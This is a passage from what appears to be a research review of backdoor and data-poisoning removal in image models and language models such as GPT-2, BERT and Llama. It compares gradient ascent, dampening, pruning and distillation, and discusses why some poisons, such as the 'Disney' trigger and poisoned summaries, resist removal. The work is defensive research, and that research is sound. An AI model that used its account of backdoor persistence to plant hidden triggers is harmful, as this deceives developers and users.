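If the model does not depend on the noise, the trace averages zero. In one example it averaged −0.346 before removal and −0.234 after further training with added noise, so about two-thirds remained. By the paper's formula, a test that wrongly flags 1% of unused noise patterns would recognise about 2.4% of the real ones before removal and 1.8% after. Being able to recognise these patterns matters for privacy, but it does not mean an attacker can control the model.

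### Why the white patch was easier to remove

These failures seem to conflict with the patch experiments, in which Goel and colleagues removed a backdoor by dampening when only 10% of the poisoned samples had been found. Schoepf and colleagues then did the same with less damage to the model. Undetected poison cannot explain the disagreement, because Pawelczyk and colleagues gave the unlearning methods every poisoned sample.

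The type of poison probably explains much of the difference in results. White-patch images share a visible feature and a false label, so a few weights can encode the link between the two. Witches' Brew images have no common pattern, and their labels are correct. Gradient ascent on them therefore lowers the probability of the correct class, which is consistent with the large drop in accuracy. Dampening also failed on interclass confusion, another poison without a trigger. Pawelczyk and colleagues likewise attribute the conflicting results on dampening to their own attacks being more adversarial.

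This explanation does not cover "Disney", which is a fixed trigger. One difference is that the attacker could poison all 355 training reviews containing the word. The remaining data then contain no reviews with the word, so further training on them would probably do little to change the backdoor. Pawelczyk and colleagues similarly propose, in general terms, that poison moves the weights in directions that training on clean samples does not reverse. They tested this on a linear model, which is weak evidence about GPT-2. Their proposal also cannot explain why ascent failed, since ascent uses the poisoned samples directly.

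The number of ascent steps might explain that. The budget for GPT-2 was one epoch. If this meant a single pass over the flagged reviews, ascent had few steps to overcome its slow start. The same computation would have allowed about 70 passes.

The methods that continue training might also have worked better if they had run longer. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison shifts the weights too far for a short repair to undo, and accuracy after the indiscriminate attack was still rising slowly at ten epochs. Dampening involves no further training, so too little training can't explain its failure.

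The choice of settings might explain dampening's results on Gaussian poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues plot selection thresholds between 0 and 0.1, whereas the paper that introduced the method used 10 for the same kind of network. If the two scales are the same, the plotted thresholds would select a large part of the network instead of the few weights with extreme ratios.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also define success differently, requiring a repaired model to match a retrained one in both accuracy and freedom from poison. Dampening lowered clean accuracy by nearly nine percentage points in the CIFAR-10 patch test, so it would have failed their standard too.

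Running the patch attack under the same protocol would show how much each difference matters, but Pawelczyk and colleagues did not do this. Other work also suggests that the attack matters. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* reports success with gradient ascent on CLIP and contrasts this with Pawelczyk and colleagues' results. *MUBox*, which also gives unlearning methods all the poisoned samples, finds that success varies with the type of attack and its settings. In its tests with flipped labels and no trigger, one method preserved accuracy with 2,500 poisoned images but not with 5,000.

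### Later removal experiments on language models

There is little evidence on removing backdoors from language models with flagged training examples. The largest experiment with gradient ascent concerns poison without a trigger. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) fine-tuned nine models, the largest with 13 billion weights, to summarise documents. The poisoned summaries reversed the document's sentiment, added toxic language, changed a fact or introduced a demographic bias, and the models then did the same when summarising ordinary documents.

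Thota and Nilizadeh flagged the poison by using influence functions to select the 20% of training examples with the largest effect on the model, then searching these for the four kinds of manipulation. At a poisoning rate of 10%, they found between 84% and 94% of the poisoned examples, with precision between 86% and 96%. Ascent ran for at most 50 steps of 16 examples each, with a step size at most half that used in fine-tuning. It stopped early if summary quality fell below 95% of its starting value.

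The table gives averages over all models and six datasets. Recovery measures how completely the unwanted behaviour disappeared. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with a reference summary, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Recovery | Change in ROUGE-1 | Minutes, without flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the flagged examples | 100% | 0 | 18 |
| Gradient ascent | 85.3% | −0.004 | 14 |
| Pruning neurons active on flagged examples | 70.0% | −0.017 | 8 |

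Ascent worked fairly well here, with little loss of summary quality, but retraining worked better and took only four minutes longer. The time saved is far less than the four- to sixfold saving that Thota and Nilizadeh claim. The case for ascent is stronger on the larger models, where it took about eight minutes and retraining took several hours, although flagging alone took about three hours. Pruning is the closest of these methods to dampening, but it removes whole neurons without accounting for how much the rest of the data depends on them.

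When Thota and Nilizadeh also spread the poison across examples with high, medium and low influence, the fraction of poison identified fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, but recovery fell only from 90.5% to 89.2%. This suggests that ascent can tolerate missed poison in text, but the baseline is uncertain because the main comparison gives 85.3% for what appears to be the same standard attack. They report recovery instead of attack success before and after ascent. They also measure only summarisation, so the effect on the models' other abilities is unknown.

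*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) addresses real backdoors, with triggers such as a rare word or a sentence in biblical style. The models tested include BERT and two language models with about 3 billion weights, but the tasks are all text classification. The detector flags inputs that arrive after deployment, because the paper assumes the developer has no training data. On one sentiment dataset, it missed none of the inputs with the rare-word trigger on BERT but 32% of them on a Llama model.

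The removal step uses distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A copy of the backdoored model, the student, learns to disagree with the original, the teacher, on flagged inputs while training normally on clean ones. Hu and colleagues report that this substantially reduced attack success and preserved clean accuracy. The disagreement term is

disagreement = sum over classes of student probability × log(student probability ÷ teacher probability)

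Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this objective has an upper limit as long as the teacher gives every class some probability. The student reaches that limit by choosing the class the teacher considers least likely. With two classes, as in two of the three datasets, this is the correct class whenever the teacher's answer is wrong. In a model that generates text, the student would choose the least likely token in the vocabulary, so the method could produce gibberish unless the developer changed the objective.

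*BackFlush* (2026) found that gradient ascent degraded a language model's weights indiscriminately, even when the loss also included ordinary training on benign text. The experiment used examples the defender had added rather than flagged poisoned samples, so it is evidence of ascent's side effects but not of how well it removes a backdoor.

*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) flags individual tokens instead of unlearning whole texts. It first trains only the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The embeddings of trigger tokens change in unusual ways during this training, so the method can identify them and alter them to weaken the backdoor. It defended pretrained language models against four attacks with minimal loss on clean tasks, but it is not yet known whether it works on more advanced models. It also requires a trigger made of particular tokens,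 which the poisoned summaries of Thota and Nilizadeh do not have.
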